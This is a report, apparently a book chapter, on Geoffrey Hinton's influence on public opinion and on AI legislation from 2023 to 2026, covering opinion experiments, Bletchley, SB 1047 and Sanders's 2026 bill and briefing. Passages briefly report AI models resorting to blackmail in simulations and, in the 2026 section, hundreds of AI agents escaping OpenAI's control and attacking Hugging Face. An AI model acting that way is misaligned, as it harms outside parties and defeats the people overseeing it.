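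The Fox News article about Hinton was among the least effective of the seven items. About 30% of its readers gave AI more prominence in their list of extinction risks afterwards, compared with 52% for an item from the Economist and 48% for a CNN interview with Stuart Russell. Concern rose by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.5 for the Economist and CNN items. The researchers suspected that the outlet mattered, since only 55% of the article's readers trusted Fox News to some degree. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small, but Hinton's reputation did not make the article unusually persuasive.

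A more recent experiment used the New York Times report on his resignation. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they gave a separate group excerpts from three texts about AI's dangers: the Times report, an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. The participants were Americans without a background in computer science, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. They answered questions, read the texts, passed a comprehension test and answered questions again. The researchers analysed results from 97 people.

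Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. They treat values between one third and three as inconclusive, and values above ten as strong evidence of an effect.

Views of AI's effect on society became more negative, with the average rating falling by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The Bayes factor of 147,324 indicates near certainty that opinions changed, but it does not measure the size of the change. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 36.87. The evidence favoured no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers, even though Hinton warned in the Times excerpt that it could replace paralegals and translators.

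The result on loss of control, the danger closest to Hinton's main argument, was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly, by 0.14 points. But the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. For example, people considered beforehand whether humans might rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off. People who read neutral explanations of AI responded to the same two sets of statements, and their agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The texts about danger may therefore have increased concern about control compared with neutral reading, but Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison.

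This experiment doesn't show the effect of the Times report alone, because everyone in the group read all three texts. The blackmail simulations might have caused most of the change. The main analysis compares people's answers only with their own earlier ones, and some people may have guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment also covers a single session, like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, so the change could have disappeared by the next day.

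By 2026, the participants in Hou's experiment had also lived through three years of argument about AI, which could have made them harder to persuade than readers in May 2023. Kestin and Soares offer some support for this. In March 2026, they surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But if newcomers are generally easier to persuade, Hinton's warning may have affected its first readers more than it affected the people in Hou's experiment.

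## Lawmakers and governments, from the 2023 hearings to the 2026 Senate briefing

Politicians began asking for Hinton's advice within days of his leaving Google. Over the next three years, governments held summits and legislators wrote bills about the dangers he had described, but they usually had other reasons for acting when they did. Congress has not yet passed a law to keep advanced AI under human control.

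### Requests for advice

On 4 May 2023, three days after the news broke, Hinton estimated that he was receiving a request to talk every two minutes. He told the Guardian that those seeking his advice included Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House, according to Royle's *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (2023). Hinton expected to disagree with the US government because he thought it would put national security first and the Defense Department would consider itself the only safe owner of the technology. He also regretted that he could offer no remedy as simple as the advice to stop burning carbon.

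The chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials at the White House that same day to discuss how to make AI products safe before release. A single newspaper interview three days earlier is unlikely to have prompted the meeting. Sanders was also already interested in the subject and had recently proposed a tax on robots to protect workers.

British officials also consulted Hinton. He told the BBC in May 2024 that he had advised people in Downing Street to adopt a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he expected AI to take many jobs. The government did not adopt one. His advice concerned employment rather than extinction, and this is one of the few cases in which he has said publicly what he told officials.

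### Congress in 2023

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held two prominent hearings on AI that year, and Hinton did not testify at either. On 16 May the subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. On 25 July it heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

Nobody seems to have counted how often legislators mentioned Hinton in these hearings, in the Congressional Record, in Canadian committees or in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. A few quotations would show that some legislators had heard of him, but not whether they gave his views more weight than Altman's or Bengio's.

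At the July hearing, senators heard Hinton's main argument from other people. Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Russell, who had co-written a popular textbook on AI, both warned that AI could escape human control. Bengio called for international cooperation, and Russell wanted a new agency. Amodei was more worried about misuse, and predicted that criminals or terrorists could use AI to help make biological weapons within two or three years. The Press Herald mentioned Hinton in its report only to say that Bengio, like him, had become more concerned. Bengio himself attributed his concern to the technology, telling the senators that he had been surprised by "the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT".

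Some people in Washington were still reluctant to discuss superintelligence. In October, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited Max Tegmark to one in a series of private AI forums. Tegmark tried to raise the subject, but another speaker recommended leaving it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Tegmark complained that Congress needed to pass laws as well as talk.

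President Joe Biden moved faster. He described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", and on 30 October he signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. His concern had many sources. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

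### The Bletchley summit

The British government was already spending money on AI safety before Hinton resigned. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had published a long newspaper essay against a race to "God-like AI" in mid-April.

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and his office afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later. Sunak responded that people would be concerned by it and that the government was looking at the question very carefully. On 7 June, in Washington, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

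This order of events suggests that the lab heads and the extinction statement were the more immediate influences. Some journalists who later traced Sunak's interest also emphasised his advisers and their connections to AI safety organisations. Hinton probably contributed indirectly. His name came first on the extinction statement's list of signatories, and Matt Clifford, who had told the BBC that the resignation showed how fast AI was advancing, became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. But Clifford worked with technology companies and followed AI closely, so he would have known about its progress without Hinton.

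Ministers who wanted to cite an authority quoted the extinction statement. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden repeated its wording at the United Nations in September. Sunak quoted it in full in a speech on 26 October and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts. It suited them better than Hinton's interviews because it was one sentence long and didn't commit the government to any specific action.

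The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or set binding rules. Hinton had no formal role in the summit, and most coverage focused on other people, especially Musk, whom Sunak interviewed on the second evening. In a paper published a week earlier, Hinton, Bengio and other researchers had asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Governments did not adopt that target at Bletchley, but they commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio as its chair. Hinton later became one of the report's many senior advisers.

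### A bill in California and a prize in Stockholm

In 2024 Hinton supported a specific bill, which he had not done when he left Google. California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers if they neglected these duties and a model caused a catastrophe. In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

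The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Eminent researchers were divided over it, with Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University among the opponents. A year later, Newsom signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

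Nine days after the veto, Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern machine learning possible. Fortune described Hinton that week as "both AI pioneer and front man of alarm". The prize changed how people could introduce him, though it was for his research and gave no support to his forecasts. Almost everyone has heard of the Nobel Prize, whereas an audience has to know something about Google and neural networks to see why his resignation mattered. The prize also set him apart from LeCun, his best-known opponent, who had shared the Turing Award with him but had no Nobel.

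### Sanders and Hinton

Hinton's clearest lasting connection with a lawmaker is with Sanders, who interviewed him in front of an audience at Georgetown University in Washington on 18 November 2025. In announcing the event, Sanders's office mentioned his October report, which warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

Jobs and inequality took up much of the evening, and the threat to jobs made the headline of Combs (2025), *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*. Hinton argued that subscriptions alone could not recoup the roughly trillion dollars AI companies were investing, so the companies were betting on selling employers a cheaper replacement for workers. He also adapted his argument about sub-goals for a political audience. He said that politicians start out wanting to do good things, then realise they need more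 control to do them, and that AIs will do the same.

The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, introduced Hinton as a Nobel laureate and mentioned his resignation further down. One student told the paper she was frightened because the person who created AI, "who should be advocating for it the most", was describing how it would take over. The same contrast between his work and his warnings had made the resignation newsworthy in 2023.

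Sanders returned to AI in a Senate speech in February 2026, calling it part of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). In April he held a panel with American and Chinese scientists. In his speech there, he described Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner and the godfather of AI, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe people out. He also quoted Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled the extinction statement, and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. All four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

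### What changed in the summer of 2026

In July, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Meta and Anthropic also reported incidents with rogue models, and researchers used AI to design new viruses. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the rogue models and the viruses when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August to demand a pause. The letter, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and similar commitments that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025.

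On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. They also wanted to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Hinton had supported a similar idea in October 2025, when he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

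The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and the House was preparing for the November elections. Sanders, Casar and Representative Lori Trahan had each called for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and 20 representatives had signed a letter requesting them. No committee was planning a hearing, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

Four days after Irwin's article, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm to warnings from Coxon and his former colleagues and did not mention Hinton. But a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

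### The briefing of 16 September

Sanders cited Coxon's post in a letter inviting senators of both parties to a private briefing to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Coxon's resignation had therefore given him the occasion for the briefing. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that it would last an hour and that the speakers would be Hinton, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Cotra could describe the latest evidence. Hinton, by far the most famous of the three, could explain why a machine might seek control.

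Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. NBC News reported the remark, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) repeated it. In May 2023 Hinton had asked people only to think hard about whether there was a solution. Now he gave lawmakers a deadline for having independent evaluators test AI models. The leading AI companies had just backed calls to slow down voluntarily, which Hinton considered better than nothing but not enough.

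Hinton told the Atlantic that the senators had responded well to one argument, a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company has to give the FDA evidence about a new medicine before it may sell it. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a model was safe, so the government would not have to prove that it was dangerous. Others had already drawn on drug and biotechnology regulation. Monmouth University had put the FDA comparison to the public in a poll in January 2023, and Tegmark had recommended biotechnology rules as a model at Schumer's forum that October. After the briefing, Tegmark also called for an "FDA for AI" and said that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

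The comparison has an obvious weakness. A medicine cannot harm the public while it sits in a laboratory, but AI agents had just escaped from companies' training environments and attacked outside computers. A check only before release would have come too late to prevent this, so regulators would also need to inspect models during development.

Because the briefing was private, most of what the public knows about its effect comes from Hinton and Tegmark, who had reasons to think it had gone well. Hinton also seems to have wanted something milder than his host, Sanders, who was asking for a pause and a permanent ban. Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was not to stop people from developing things.

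### What Congress did next

Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September, a week after the briefing. It would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Anyone who broke its restrictions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compared to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The briefing cannot have prompted the bill, because Sanders and Casar had already announced the ban, the pause and the regulator on 3 September. At most, the briefing could have influenced details they added later.

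Other senators preferred narrower measures. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wanted to make companies build a "kill switch" into AI systems, and planned to ask the Senate on the day of the briefing to pass his bill without a formal vote. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought anything broader "would be impossible" before the elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had led the 2023 hearings together and were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

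None of this produced a law in September. Before the briefing, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a separate bipartisan group of senators hoped to introduce an AI safety bill in mid-September. By 29 September their talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold wrote that it was unclear whether the group could introduce a bill before the elections. That day Trump met AI executives at the White House. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Many Democrats had told Solender that they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority.

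In 2026, lawmakers mostly cited recent incidents and warnings from people inside the companies as their reasons to act. Sanders also cited Hinton, and in April described him as a Nobel Prize winner. It was mainly journalists who still brought up Google. Common Dreams, for example, mentioned both the prize and the resignation when it announced the September briefing. These examples are few and many involve Sanders, so other legislators may talk about Hinton differently.

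At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used his resignation much as Hinton had used his. He told a subcommittee chaired by Hawley that he had left partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and partly "so I could speak more freely". Hinton had no comparable incident to describe in May 2023, but Kokotajlo could point to the Hugging Face attack, in which he said about a thousand agents had taken part. He warned in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger.
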